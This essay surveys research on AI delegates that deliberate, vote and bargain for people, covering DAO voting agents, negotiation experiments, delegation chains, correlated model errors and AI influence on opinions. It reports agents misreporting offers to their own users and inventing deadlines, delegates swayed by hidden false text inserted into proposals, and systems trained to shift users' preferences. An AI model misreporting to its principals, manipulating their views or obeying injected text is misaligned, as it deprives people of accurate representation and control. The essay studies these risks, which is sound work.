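People whose agents were less cooperative more strongly preferred delegates to direct discussion. One participant complained that an agent had been "steamrolled". Uncooperative agents also had more influence in the simulations, so users would have two reasons to choose them. If everyone did, nobody would gain an advantage and groups might find it harder to compromise. Eighty percent of participants were at least moderately worried that people would manipulate the process.

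### Changing one's mind

Supporters of deliberation value it partly because people change their minds when they hear one another's reasons. In the human experiment, participants divided the budget on their own before and after each process. Their answers moved almost as much when an agent spoke for them (an average of 13.9 percentage points) as when they took part directly (15.4 points). Some of this movement may be ordinary inconsistency, since people often answer differently when asked the same question twice.

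However, they watched the discussion, and the researchers asked for their reactions after each round. On Habermolt, users are usually absent and may never learn what the other agents argued. A user might read the winning statement later and reconsider her view, but the developers cannot tell whether the statement or something else changed her mind.

A delegate can respond to arguments that its principal hasn't heard. Anthis and colleagues told their agents that they could change the position they argued for if the discussion disproved a person's reasons, as long as they presented the new position as something the person might think. This keeps an agent from defending a mistake. But a group of such delegates could reach a decision for reasons that none of the people they represent has considered. If the council later asked residents why they had chosen the park, the residents would have to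 look up the reasons. Burke wanted those who heard the arguments to decide, but here only the agents hear the arguments and decide.

The simplest remedy is to report the arguments to the principal before the decision. Her agent could send her the best argument against her view and ask whether it changes her mind. This takes a few minutes instead of an evening, but the low rate of corrections on Habermolt suggests that many people would not reply.

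### Votes in a blockchain organization

A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a group whose members use digital tokens to vote on its money and rules, and members with more tokens have more votes. In September 2024, Arbitrum DAO, which helps govern a blockchain network, lent the voting power of 7 million tokens to a project called Event Horizon for one year. The project ran a pool that let people with few tokens vote with much more weight than their holdings gave them. In the first six months, only about 10 to 15 people voted on each proposal.

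Event Horizon then let users create AI agents that voted for them. Users set up an agent by answering a few questions, which took less than two minutes, and within two weeks there were 150 agents. Users could preview their agents' votes and override them in a chat. In a separate post, Event Horizon reasoned that users who kept their agents running were presumably satisfied with the agents' votes, but Habermolt's experience suggests that these users may not have checked them.

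Event Horizon argued that 10,000 agents voting with 90% accuracy would be better than 10 people casting their own votes. The numbers are hypothetical, and the argument fails if the errors favor one side. If all 1,000 wrong votes go to "yes", a proposal with only 4,100 real supporters passes with 5,100 votes. Ten volunteers could also easily produce a result that most members oppose, so neither option is reliable without evidence about which way the agents err.

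The agents also depended on Event Horizon, the company that ran them. It could read users' conversations with their agents, and it planned to freeze groups of agents that seemed to belong to one person. To calm fears about the size of its voting pool, it offered to abstain from contentious votes that the pool was likely to decide. This rule would protect the DAO from faulty agents, but it would also prevent users from influencing those votes through their agents.

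Other members objected that they had lent the tokens to help people vote and had never approved the switch to AI. One of them, the research group L2BEAT, put the pool's future to a vote that ended on 5 June 2025. L2BEAT's *Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* records that the pool was then the DAO's 19th biggest delegate. Of the voting power cast, 69.8% went to cutting the pool to 100,000 tokens, 7.9% to closing it and 0.5% to leaving it unchanged, while 21.8% abstained.

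Event Horizon's own pool voted for the cut by 189 to 25, according to the forum thread *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*. The vote is weak evidence that the agents judged independently, because Event Horizon's team had publicly supported the proposal and the agents could read the forum. In the same thread, the delegate group SEEDGov asked who controlled the 187 active agents when barely 18 people had voted in December. According to an update in the thread, the return of 6.9 million tokens to the treasury had begun.

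The DAO kept control of its AI delegates in a way that Habermolt's users mostly did not. Its members could see how large the pool was and had their own voting power outside it. Several also follow the DAO's affairs closely as delegates. A town that gave every resident an AI delegate would need a similar check, such as a council or independent auditor that could suspend the delegates without asking them.

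People who write proposals may also learn to word them to sway the agents. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, a political scientist describes using Claude Opus 4.5 to build a delegate that votes on shareholder proposals. It opposed a proposal at Microsoft for the reasons he would have given, but supported it after he added hidden text with false claims about who was in favor. A second delegate, which followed the principles of a leading shareholder advisory firm, changed its vote on another proposal after he inserted a visible paragraph calling the subject a priority for investors. Event Horizon's agents read forum discussions as well as proposals, so anyone able to post there could have tried something similar.

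An AI agent in *DAO-AI* (2025) matched the final outcome of past DAO (decentralized autonomous organization) proposals about 93% of the time. This is weak evidence about AI delegates because the agent's votes were simulated and it represented nobody in particular.

### People who would otherwise have no say

Defenders of AI delegates can reply that comparing delegates with attentive citizens who speak for themselves is unfair. As the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* points out, tools that help people deliberate still reach only those who are willing and able to show up. The nurse who works nights will miss the meeting on the bicycle lane whether or not she has a delegate. An imperfect delegate that she rarely checks may give her more influence than having no one there to represent her.

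This is a strong argument for delegates that know what their principals think. But when a delegate doesn't know, it may harm the people it is supposed to include. Suppose 20 of a town's 100 residents attend a meeting and vote 12 to 8 for a road over a park. The 80 absent residents are evenly divided, so the town prefers the road 52 to 48. Their delegates know the views of half the people on each side and vote for the model's default, "park", on behalf of the rest. The park wins 68 to 32. Without delegates, the meeting would have chosen the road, as most residents wanted, although 80 of them had no say.

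If the delegates had abstained whenever they didn't know, the road would have won by 32 to 28, with 60 people represented instead of 20. Habermolt's rules are meant to encourage such abstentions. Agents should join a debate only when they know enough about their users, and should say they have no clear position when the profile doesn't provide one. But the agents themselves judge whether they know enough, and the 36 opinions with the same opening suggest that some may overestimate what they know. A town could test this by asking delegates about issues on which their principals had never expressed a view and counting how many abstained.

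## AI agents that bargain for people

When two AI agents bargain, each can do exactly what its principal wants and the two can still reach a result that both principals dislike.

### Control and cooperation

In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) model this problem mathematically. In a delegation game, each principal leaves every decision to one agent, and the agents then deal with each other. Each outcome has two sets of payoffs, one based on its value to the principals and the other on the goals the agents actually pursue. The model distinguishes problems of control, where an agent fails to act as its principal would want, from problems of cooperation, where the agents fail to work well together.

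Either problem can come from preferences or from ability. A self-driving car might take the motorway because it gives speed more weight than its passenger does, or because it can't work out that the coast road is better. Two cars might jam the same road because they can't communicate, or because each passenger wants that road to herself. Sourbut and colleagues therefore use four measures, each of which has a maximum of 1:

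| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Control | How similar an agent's preferences are to its principal's | How much of what an agent could gain, given what the others do, it actually gains |
| Cooperation | How similar the agents' preferences are to one another | How far the agents avoid the losses that come from each pursuing its own goal |

To measure individual alignment, they first put both sets of payoffs on a common scale, because an agent that scores three outcomes 10, 20 and 30 has the same preferences as a principal who scores them 1, 2 and 3. They subtract a midpoint, such as the average, from each payoff and divide by the overall size of the resulting numbers. If *û* stands for the principal's rescaled payoffs and *u* for the agent's, then

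individual alignment = 1 − ½ ‖*û* − *u*‖,

where the double bars mean the distance between the two lists of numbers. Identical preferences have a distance of 0 and an alignment of 1. Opposite preferences have a distance of 2 and an alignment of 0.

### Two towns and a river

Suppose two towns draw water from the same river during a drought, and each lets an AI agent decide whether to save water. The payoffs are as follows:

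| | Town B saves | Town B does not save |
|---|---|---|
| Town A saves | 3 for each | 0 for A, 4 for B |
| Town A does not save | 4 for A, 0 for B | 1 for each |

Both agents share their towns' preferences exactly and never make a mistake. If Town B saves, Town A gets 4 by not saving and 3 by saving. If Town B doesn't save, Town A gets 1 by not saving and 0 by saving. Town A's agent therefore chooses not to save, and Town B's agent reasons the same way. The towns end up with 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had saved.

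Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss can be almost as large as one likes, even when every agent has perfect individual alignment and capability. If each town got 99 when both save, 1 when neither saves, 0 when it alone saves, and 100 when only the other saves, the faithful agents would still end at 1 each. They also construct games in which the agents have almost the same preferences and still do nearly as badly as possible.

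Less faithful agents would serve these towns better. Suppose each agent cared only about the two towns' combined total. Saving always adds 2 to that total, so both agents would save and each town would get 3. But each agent's alignment with its own town would be only about 0.47 by the formula above, with the average as the midpoint and straight-line distance, so an auditor who examined the agents one at a time would recommend the faithful pair.

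So even if each person controls their own agent, the group may not control the result. Each town can instruct, correct and dismiss its agent, but the two towns do not jointly control the river. Suppose the drought gets worse and both towns come to value a full river more, so that saving together is worth 3.9 to each instead of 3. The agents still don't save. Each agent would pass a responsiveness test if tested alone, even though the shared change in the towns' preferences has no effect on the outcome.

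### Contracts between agents

Two mayors with the same payoffs would face the same dilemma, so AI agents did not create it, but current models do not resolve it on their own. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on four dilemmas of this kind and told each model to maximize its own points. The recent models nearly always made the selfish choice. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated more often, about half the time in most of the games.

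The researchers then changed the rules in ways that, in theory, allow selfish players to cooperate. On their scale, 0% means everyone is selfish and 100% means everyone cooperates.

| Rule | Average result |
|---|---|
| No change | 7% |
| New partners each round, whose past choices the agents can see | 23% to 32% |
| The same partners each round | 59% |
| A mediator that agents can allow to choose for them | 70% |
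| Contracts with payments between agents | 80% |

A contract would also work on the river, without changing how faithful the agents are. Suppose a town that doesn't save must pay 2 to a town that does. If Town B saves, Town A now gets 3 by saving and 2 by not saving. If Town B doesn't save, Town A gets 2 by saving and 1 by not saving. Saving is now the better choice in both cases, as it would be with any payment above 1.

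Somebody has to measure the water and enforce the payment, and the towns have to let their agents sign. Even then, Tewolde and colleagues point out that everyone rejecting the contract and behaving selfishly remains a stable outcome. In their experiment the agents also proposed the contracts and voted on them. Towns that allowed this would probably get more water, but their agents would decide the terms unless the towns reviewed the contract before it took effect.

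A field trial in June 2026 showed a small version of the river problem. The organizers of a month-long gathering in Northern California offered participants personal AI agents and set up 239. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* reports that the agents, each working for its own user, used up the shared credits that paid for all of them. They also found so many promising introductions that arranging the meetings became a burden. Separately, AI personas based on the participants divided $10,000 of community money among local projects, and nobody asked the participants to confirm the result.

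### A market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents traded real goods for people. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude, in interviews of less than ten minutes, what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each person's agent had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

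Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, but only one counted. In two of the others, a random draw gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus made about two more deals on average. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences were large relative to the median price of $12. The same seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

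The participants hardly noticed the difference between the models. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result, a split that could easily be due to chance. These people had seen the results of all four markets, whereas a seller in an ordinary market would see only one and have even less reason to replace her agent.

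Some participants asked their agents to be friendly, and others told them to bargain hard. Hard bargaining had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Sellers who asked for it got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews. Participants could influence a deal by setting its limits, but apparently not by telling the agent how to negotiate. The model used as their agent, which they did not choose, mattered more.

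Because the models were assigned at random, the experiment is good evidence that the stronger model caused the better prices in this market. It doesn't show how large the gap would be elsewhere. The participants were volunteers from an AI company trading spare belongings with colleagues, using money from their employer, and they had little reason to exploit a weak agent. A tenant whose agent negotiates with a large landlord's agent might lose far more than $2.45.

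The findings of no effect are weaker still, because with 69 people the researchers could have missed a moderate benefit from hard bargaining. Another experiment suggests that instructions can matter. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports that Imas and colleagues had people write the prompts for their negotiating agents, and that the resulting deals varied more than deals between humans did.

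If stronger models do win better deals, people who can afford them will gain a little on every transaction, much as some personas gained influence in Anthis and colleagues' simulated deliberations. Buyers could at least use independent tests to judge how good an agent is. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares agents' deals with what game theory predicts for skilled negotiators, which shows whether an agent creates value, gives it away to the other side or loses it through delay. This requires knowing what each outcome is worth to the principal, so it works better in a laboratory than on a finished deal.

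### Staying involved

The employees in Project Deal could not intervene once bargaining began. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of keeping a user involved. In 11,200 simulated negotiations with eight models, some agents received written instructions, while others could consult a user, played by another model, who also had to approve the final deal. Parties with a user earned 13.7% more on average. The benefit came from what users told their agents, not from their approval. Users who answered only with phrases like "I'll leave it to you" produced no gain, and those who gave guidance only at the start produced roughly half the gain.

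However, agents with a user were also about twice as likely to mislead or improperly pressure the other side, or to offer terms outside the negotiation. In 14.3% of games they misbehaved toward their own users, for example by reporting an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48, or by inventing a deadline. This behavior was not linked to better results.

The user could not read the messages between the agents, so she had to approve each deal based on her agent's account of it. She had formal authority, but her agent could take much of the real authority by misreporting the offers. Showing her the other side's offers directly would remove that risk.

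People like to keep the final decision even when it costs them money. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 243 people trade colored chips in groups of three. Each person played one game with an AI advisor that suggested trades, one with a coach that commented on their proposals, and one with a delegate that could trade for them. The advisor was the favorite, chosen by 44% of participants, while only 19% preferred the delegate. Yet the groups' total gains rose significantly only in games with the delegate. The same model produced good proposals in all three roles, but people often changed or ignored its suggestions when they could. Players who didn't use the delegate also gained when others in their group used it, because they received better offers.

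This is good evidence that agents can find trades people miss. But the experimenters had fixed the value of every chip, and the model had access to its user's values. A household negotiating over a wind farm has no such figures for its view or its sleep. If it rejects a trade its agent recommends, it may be making a mistake or discovering how much it cares about the view.

### Bargaining for large groups

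The economist Ronald Coase argued that a polluter and a neighbor could settle their conflict privately if bargaining were easy. With thousands of neighbors it is hard, because somebody has to find them all, agree on terms with them and enforce the result. Krier argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI agents could remove most of these obstacles. A delivery company's agent might pay residents when its diesel truck drives down their street, and pay more where a child has asthma. If a factory planned to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name a joint price. Krier would keep money out of decisions about a community's values and give everyone an equal vote.

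Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Obadia (2026) describes a similar vision in a document setting out a research program at ARIA, a British government research agency. In it, AI agents act as "faithful representatives" that negotiate cheaply for people and verify what others promise. If this worked, it would increase collective control as well as efficiency, since residents who now learn about a factory's plans too late could set terms for those plans.

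Suppose the extra emissions would earn the factory $1 million and harm each of the 10,000 residents by $150, or $1.5 million in total. If the residents have a right to clean air, their agents demand at least $1.5 million and the factory drops the plan. If the factory has a right to pollute, the residents can each pay it $100, or $1 million in total, to drop the plan. The air stays clean either way, but in the second case the residents are $1 million poorer, and some may not have $100 to spare. Krier accepts that somebody has to decide who starts with the right, and leaves that decision to democratic politics.

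The second case has the same structure as the river. Each resident gains if the coalition pays, but she gains more if the others pay and she does not. An agent perfectly faithful to her might therefore claim that she doesn't mind the smoke. If enough agents did this, the coalition would never raise the money. Faster communication doesn't remove this incentive, so the residents would need something like a tax, or a contract that takes effect only if nearly everyone signs.

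If a developer needs the consent of every homeowner on a street, each owner can hold out for a huge payment. Krier proposes a bargaining club in which owners privately enter the lowest payment they would accept and software turns their answers into one offer at a common price. Krier says exaggerating wouldn't increase an owner's payment, but it could if that owner's answer is the highest and the highest answer sets the price. Suppose nine owners would accept $20,000 and the tenth $30,000, while the developer would pay each up to $40,000. The tenth owner gets an extra $10,000 by entering $40,000 instead of $30,000. She risks losing the deal if she overestimates the developer's limit, and Krier would charge a fee to people who habitually name very high prices.

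Bargaining still requires institutions, even when AI agents make it easy. Imas and Krishnan gave each AI agent in a group one good and had it try to obtain another. Barter worked in very small groups, but with 8 to 12 agents, fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. A central planner helped only slightly. The agents could also issue IOUs, but never began to use them as money. When Imas and Krishnan set up an exchange with money, every agent obtained the good it was trying to get.

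Krier agrees that the state has to enforce the agents' contracts, which leaves nobody to enforce a contract against the state. A government could accept a deal with its citizens' agents and break it a year later. Krier hopes public records of each deal would make breaking it politically damaging. That depends on citizens already having some power over the government. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that AI could make people's labor and taxes unnecessary, even an excellent negotiator would have little to offer on their behalf.

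### Whose side the agent is on

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) distinguishes agents that serve the companies running them from "agent advocates", which users control and which act only for them. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar expect company-controlled agents to dominate by default, because the large online platforms already have the users, data and money. Such an agent could favor sellers who pay the platform, and a user who had stopped comparing products herself would be less likely to notice. She would also find it hard to switch to a rival's agent, since it would lack what hers had learned about her over the years. Meta's plan to charge businesses for sales that Muse helps complete creates an incentive to favor paying sellers.

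An agent advocate would run on the user's own device or in a private, encrypted part of the cloud. It could search across platforms, contact sellers directly and do some of the tiring organizing that collective action by users requires. Kapoor and colleagues argue that this requires capable models that no platform can withdraw, affordable computing power and rules that stop platforms from blocking users' agents. Agents would also need credentials that identify who is responsible for them, and independent clearinghouses would check their transactions for fraud and collusion. *The Coasean Singularity*, an economic analysis of AI agents in markets, likewise concludes that much depends on whether agents work inside one platform or across several.

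They admit that people may prefer the convenience of a platform's agent, that a company that starts by building advocates may later change course, and that nobody yet knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty. Krier is more optimistic and expects users to abandon disloyal agents quickly when switching is easy. Project Deal gives some reason to doubt this, because its participants barely noticed when a weaker model represented them. An agent that secretly favored certain sellers would probably be harder to detect than one that was bad at haggling.

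More loyal agents would not have helped the two towns, because their agents were already perfect advocates. Kapoor and colleagues concede that agent advocates do not address collective action problems or collusion among agents.

### Agents that hire other agents

A bargaining agent may pass parts of its job to others. Suppose a household tells its agent that a wind farm's noise matters most at night, because a child sleeps badly. The agent hires a second agent to assess the noise, and the second hires a third to measure it, asking only for the daily average. That average doesn't show how loud the nights are, which was the household's main concern, even though the third agent did exactly what the second requested.

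*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) warns that agents tend to carry out any request that doesn't break a safety rule, so small misunderstandings spread down the chain of delegation. It says an agent should question requests that are harmless but unclear. Its framework has five general requirements. Agents should continually assess the abilities and workload of those they hire, and replace them mid-task if necessary. Records should show who did what. Markets with reliable reputations should match agents to tasks, and safeguards should keep one failure from spreading to the whole network.

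Several more specific rules follow from these:

- An agent should hand over a task only if somebody can check the result. If nobody can, it should divide the task into smaller parts until each part is checkable.
- An agent should pass on only the permissions that the task requires. The noise assessor needs a map of the site, but not the lowest payment the household would accept.
- Each agent should check the work of the agent it hired and sign a report. The household's agent then checks the second agent's work, along with the evidence that the second agent checked the third's.
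- Each agent is liable to the one that hired it for everything done further down the chain, and can seek compensation from the agent it hired.

A household can't audit agents it has never heard of. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the delegation chain or stop and ask the person it acts for to grant new authority. If the agent accepts liability, the household can be compensated for a bad deal, but only a request for authority lets the household decide whether to go on. Since people who receive too many requests start approving them unread, the framework reserves requests for uncertain or serious cases. Tomašev and colleagues also warn against putting a person into the chain merely to take the blame.

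The rule about checkable tasks applies only partly to bargaining. An agent can divide a wind farm deal into terms that others can check, such as a noise limit, a payment and a completion date. But no test can establish whether the payment is worth the noise, so the household has to judge that itself. Checking also costs money, and Tomašev and colleagues worry that safe delegation could become a luxury. They propose a minimum level of reliability for all users. Without one, a household with a cheap, unchecked agent could have to negotiate with a developer who has paid for both a stronger model and the checks.

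## What happens when AI intermediaries are combined

An instruction can lose its original purpose as it passes from one bargaining agent to the next. A political decision could also pass through a chain of intermediaries that each do a different job, with nobody responsible for checking the whole process.

### One budget, four stages

Suppose a city has to divide its transport budget between buses and roads. After a winter of cancelled buses, residents would on average want buses to get 60% of the money, up from 50%, if they thought it over by themselves. But most of them ask an AI advisor first, and its answers affect what they want. Their delegates state those wishes in the city's consultation, and a summarizer condenses the statements into a few pages. The head of transport gives the pages to her own AI advisor, which recommends a figure, and she signs it.

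If each stage passes on 90% of any change it receives and fills the rest with the model default, as Chen and colleagues assume for a single delegate, the 10-point change in opinion moves the budget by about 6.6 points. If each stage passes on only 70%, the budget moves by 2.4 points.

| Change in the share for buses, in points | 90% a stage | 70% a stage |
|---|---|---|
| What residents would want by themselves | 10 | 10 |
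| After their advisors | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| After their delegates | 8.1 | 4.9 |
| After the summarizer | 7.3 | 3.4 |
| After the official's advisor | 6.6 | 2.4 |

If *λ* is the fraction each stage passes on, *x* is what residents would want by themselves, and every stage has the same default *d*, then

outcome = *λ*⁴*x* + (1 − *λ*⁴)*d*.

Suppose buses get 30% of the budget by default. Residents who want 60% get about 50% when *λ* is 0.9 and 37% when it is 0.7. When *λ* is 0.7, buses would get only 47% even if every resident wanted to spend the whole budget on them.

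This calculation assumes that every stage passes on the same fraction, that the default stays fixed and that nobody bypasses the chain. A real chain might do better, because residents can ignore their advisors and the head of transport may ride the bus and see the service firsthand. It might also exaggerate a change, for instance if a summarizer reported 49% support as "opposition" and 51% as "support". In a yes-or-no decision, the lost points would matter only when opinion was fairly close to the threshold.

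Nobody has measured these fractions for a complete political chain. Anthis and colleagues came closest to a complete chain in an experiment with real participants, where a single Gemini model did every job from interviewing people to writing the budget. But they mainly asked participants how they felt about the process, so the experiment doesn't show how much the budget would have changed if a participant had wanted something else.

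### Shared errors

If the stages had different defaults, some of their errors would cancel out. Suppose the residents' advisors and the summarizer default to 30% for buses, while the delegates and the official's advisor default to 90%. With *λ* at 0.9, residents who want 60% get about 61% instead of 50%. Opposite defaults can therefore bring the result closer to what people want today, but a 10-point change in opinion would still move the budget by only 6.6 points.

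Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

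The same people may therefore lose out at every stage. In one part of the study, up to 20 simulated employers each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been unrelated, only 0.3% would have got none. Some of those applicants were presumably weaker, which any good ranking would reflect. But a resident's comment that confuses one model is probably also more likely than average to confuse the next.

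*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors. If their errors are of similar size, averaging the three forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only about 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent. Errors would be somewhat correlated among any forecasters, because surprising events lead them all to make similar mistakes. But Spiro cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 among people, which suggests that surprise explains only part of the correlation among the models.

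Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, warns that whether models agree too much depends on how often one expects independent models to agree. Many models will get a hard question wrong simply because it is hard. For a chain of AI intermediaries in politics, it matters more whether the models depart from people's wishes in the same direction. *IssueBench* (2025), a set of 2.49 million writing requests on political issues, provides some evidence that they do. On a subset of 20 issues, all the models tested leaned the same way.

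### Delegates that change sides

Errors can also grow within a stage when delegates talk to one another. *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld et al., 2024) reports an early experiment in which AI agents argued as Republicans and Democrats about topics such as climate change and gun violence. A third agent, told only that it was American, represented the model's default views. It kept its position while the partisans moved toward it, and they moved the same way when the researchers left it out. Even two Republican agents became more moderate when they talked to each other, whereas people who talk with their own side tend to become more extreme.

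Those models are now old, and some newer ones hold their positions better. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) gave groups of ten agents firm views for or against subsidies for electric cars, then surveyed them over 20 rounds, with and without discussion. Without discussion, every agent stayed on its side in all five models tested this way. With discussion, agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash remained in two camps, but only 60% of Claude Opus 5 agents ended on their original side.

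A delegate may have good reason to change sides in response to a better argument. But these agents were assigned the same views and followed the same procedure, so whether a delegate kept to a resident's position would depend partly on which model represented her. A city that tested its delegates one at a time would have given all five models a perfect score. The experiment covered only two economic issues, with a few runs per model, so the ranking of models could differ on other subjects.

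A group of agents can develop a preference that none of its members had. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 agents play a game in which randomly paired agents each picked a letter and scored a point if they matched. The agents remembered only their last five rounds and weren't told they belonged to a group. Groups still settled on a single letter, usually within about 15 rounds. With two letters to choose from, agents with no memory of earlier rounds picked each about equally often, but groups settled on one much more often than the other.

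The bias came from how agents reacted to their experience. In the case the researchers examined closely, an agent almost always repeated a letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. By the third round, its choices also depended on which letter had succeeded, not just how often, and repeated meetings amplified that small difference. Enough agents programmed to always use the other letter could convert the whole group.

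Choosing a letter is far simpler than choosing a policy, but delegates discussing the city's budget would also have to settle on shared terms. Whether they call bus funding a "subsidy" or an "investment" matters politically. Testing each delegate separately wouldn't reveal which word the group would adopt, or whether someone who controlled a block of delegates could change it.

### Accurate reports of altered views

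The calculation for the city's budget starts with what residents would want without their advisors, but a test of their delegates can't, because it compares what each delegate says with what its resident says she wants after talking to her advisor. If the advisors absorb three of the 10 points and the delegates report the remaining seven perfectly, every delegate passes the test.

Experiments on writing assistants show how an AI system could alter people's views without their noticing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. An assistant that suggested text for one side changed both what people wrote and what they said they believed afterward.

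Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues at Cornell University followed this up with two more experiments, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized tests in education. As they typed, some saw suggestions that favored the tests and could be inserted by pressing a key. On a five-point scale, their views ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position than those of people who wrote without help. About 30% of those who saw suggestions inserted none of them, and their views shifted too. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect.

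The second experiment measured 1,097 people's views weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, felons' right to vote, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Their views again moved toward the assistant's side, while the control group's did not. Neither warning some people about the bias beforehand nor telling others afterward reduced the effect. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

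Suppose a resident writes her comment on the bus budget with such an assistant, and her delegate interviews her the next day. The delegate reports her new view correctly, and she approves its statement. If she later changes her mind, the delegate changes its statement, so it is responsive as well as accurate. Detecting that something went wrong requires her answer from before she used the assistant, or answers from similar people who never used it. Williams-Ceci and colleagues designed experiments to collect both kinds of evidence, but a city normally has neither.

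They measured only short-term effects, so the shift may fade. It may also build up, since *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* found that people who repeatedly interact with biased AI systems become more biased themselves. If each year of advice closed a tenth of the remaining gap between a resident's view and the model default, seven years would close just over half of the original gap, and her delegate could still represent her current views accurately every year. Some people may resist this influence better. Spiro looked for signs that skilled human forecasters had absorbed the models' errors after ChatGPT appeared and found none, though the test was too small to rule out a modest effect.

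An AI system could learn to influence people in this way without anyone intending it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, studied what happens when developers train a system to satisfy preferences that the system can change. In one example, a man named Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some anyway, he scores that first round at −100. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores every further round at +100. After three rounds the total is 100, so a system trained to maximize his satisfaction as he feels it at the time will convert him.

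Using his original preferences as the standard would protect Bob here, but if he were already a conspiracy theorist when training began, the system would try to keep him one. Asking him again every year might not help, because he might repeat the view the system had reinforced. Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards for handling changing preferences. Each either rewarded some undesirable influence or was so cautious that in many cases the system could do nothing.

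The same AI systems could both shape voters' views and turn those views into law. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, Altman (2026) imagines a European country in 2029 where a secretly financed AI model stirs up anger about immigration, drafts a citizens' initiative on mass deportation and organizes the signature collection. The measure passes with 58% of the vote. The scenario includes fraud, such as a fake recording of a politician, but even without fraud, the vote count would show only that most voters supported the measure, not how they came to support it.

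### Changing every intermediary at once

A company that supplies a model to millions of people can change all of their intermediaries in one evening, often by editing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. Elon Musk's company xAI did this several times in 2025 with its chatbot Grok, which answers questions on the social network X.

In May 2025, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that an employee had made an unauthorized change directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic (Newsday, 2025). Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that the employee got around the company's review process for such changes.

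In July 2025, an update to Grok brought back old instructions by mistake, and the chatbot posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

Other changes were less obvious. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the newspaper asked Grok 41 political questions under system prompts that xAI had used at different times. By 11 July, the updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. About a third of the answers, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left (FlowingData, 2025). xAI could therefore move Grok's politics quickly but not precisely. The newspaper did not test whether users' opinions also moved.

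A provider can also retrain the model without changing any prompts. Taubenfeld and colleagues trained a small model on 2,000 answers it had written while playing a Republican, which took under ten minutes on one graphics card. They then repeated the debates using the same descriptions of the Republican and Democratic characters, and the agents' positions moved toward the Republican side. Someone whose delegate ran on such a model could reread her instructions and find nothing wrong.

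In the city's chain, if all four stages share a default and that default moves by 10 points, the budget moves by 10 × (1 − *λ*⁴) points. The budget moves 3.4 points when each stage passes on 90% and 7.6 points when each passes on 70%. At 70%, a change in the model's default moves the budget about three times as far as an equal change in what residents want. The two changes have equal effects when each stage passes on about 84%.

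*Playing with the dials of belief* considers a provider that, without malice, makes its assistants more soothing and hopeful in political conversations. If training had often flagged anger about policing or inequality as unsafe, the change could dampen that anger more than anger about taxes. Someone who told her advisor about an unfair arrest might leave the conversation calmer and no longer ask her delegate to raise it. Officials might then conclude that complaints about the police had fallen. People outside the large providers know little about such settings or how often they change.

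### Influence and replacement

How much an advisor influences people's preferences and how it does so both matter, even though a defender of these systems could reply that people already influence each other's preferences.

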